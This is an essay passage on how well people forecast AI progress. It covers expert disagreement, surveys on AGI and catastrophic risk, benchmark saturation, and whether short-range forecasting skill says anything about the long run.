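Forecasters have often underestimated ordinary technologies that were improving quickly. Solar panels are well understood, yet for years the International Energy Agency's main scenarios showed installations levelling off while actual installations kept growing. People tend to assume that rapid growth is about to slow down, and the AI experts who did not expect an 8-hour horizon until 2030 may have done the same. If AI had become unpredictable in a new way, extrapolating past trends should have stopped working, but in the 2022 tournament extrapolation did at least as well as the forecasters.

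Individual abilities have improved less predictably than average performance. In one example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models suddenly got better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. Details are harder to predict than averages in the weather too, so the jumps don't need a new explanation.

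Experts disagree widely. On one question from 2025, a quarter of them put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In interviews with 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those in AI companies. But the experts Armstrong and Sotala studied already contradicted each other, so it isn't clear that disagreement has grown.

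Some of the disagreement is about whether AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and that 22.3% said AGI already exists and 3.9% said it is impossible. The poll is small, but two people who look at the same systems and disagree about whether AGI has arrived mostly disagree about what "AGI" means, and they might make identical forecasts of what AI will do next year.

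Fast change also makes tests obsolete sooner, because a test cannot distinguish between AI systems once they all get full marks. METR can write longer tasks, so this is mostly an ordinary problem. It would become a new kind of problem with superintelligence, because METR measures a task by how long it takes a person. A task that no person could ever complete has no length on that scale, so forecasters would need a measure that does not depend on people.

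None of this shows that forecasting has become worse. Forecasts of test scores three years ahead failed badly, while forecasts one year ahead did fairly well, but different people made them about different tests. Nobody scored a comparable set in the 1990s, so we can't compare how far ahead people could forecast then and now.

### Where the forecasts stop

The scored forecasts here all concern the approach to superintelligence: test scores, revenue and the date of some ability. They therefore don't show how well people can predict the world beyond it, though people do make forecasts that reach that far. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5% a year earlier. In a later Forecasting Research Institute project with 22 people, one group put the chance of an AI-caused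 existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%.

The people who best predict next year's AI don't agree about the long run. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the questions settled so far had almost no connection with how likely they thought disaster was. Among the 421 forecasters of 2025, those who expected machines to beat people at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. So for now, a good short-range record is little reason to trust anyone's view of what comes after superintelligence.

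In *My AI Opinions*, the writer of Astral Codex Ten estimates how long it will take AI to do half of office jobs once it is able to do 90% of them. He gives a 25% chance of less than three years and a 50% chance of less than ten. He won't give a 75% estimate because he thinks that by then other changes will have made the idea of a technology gradually spreading through the economy obsolete.
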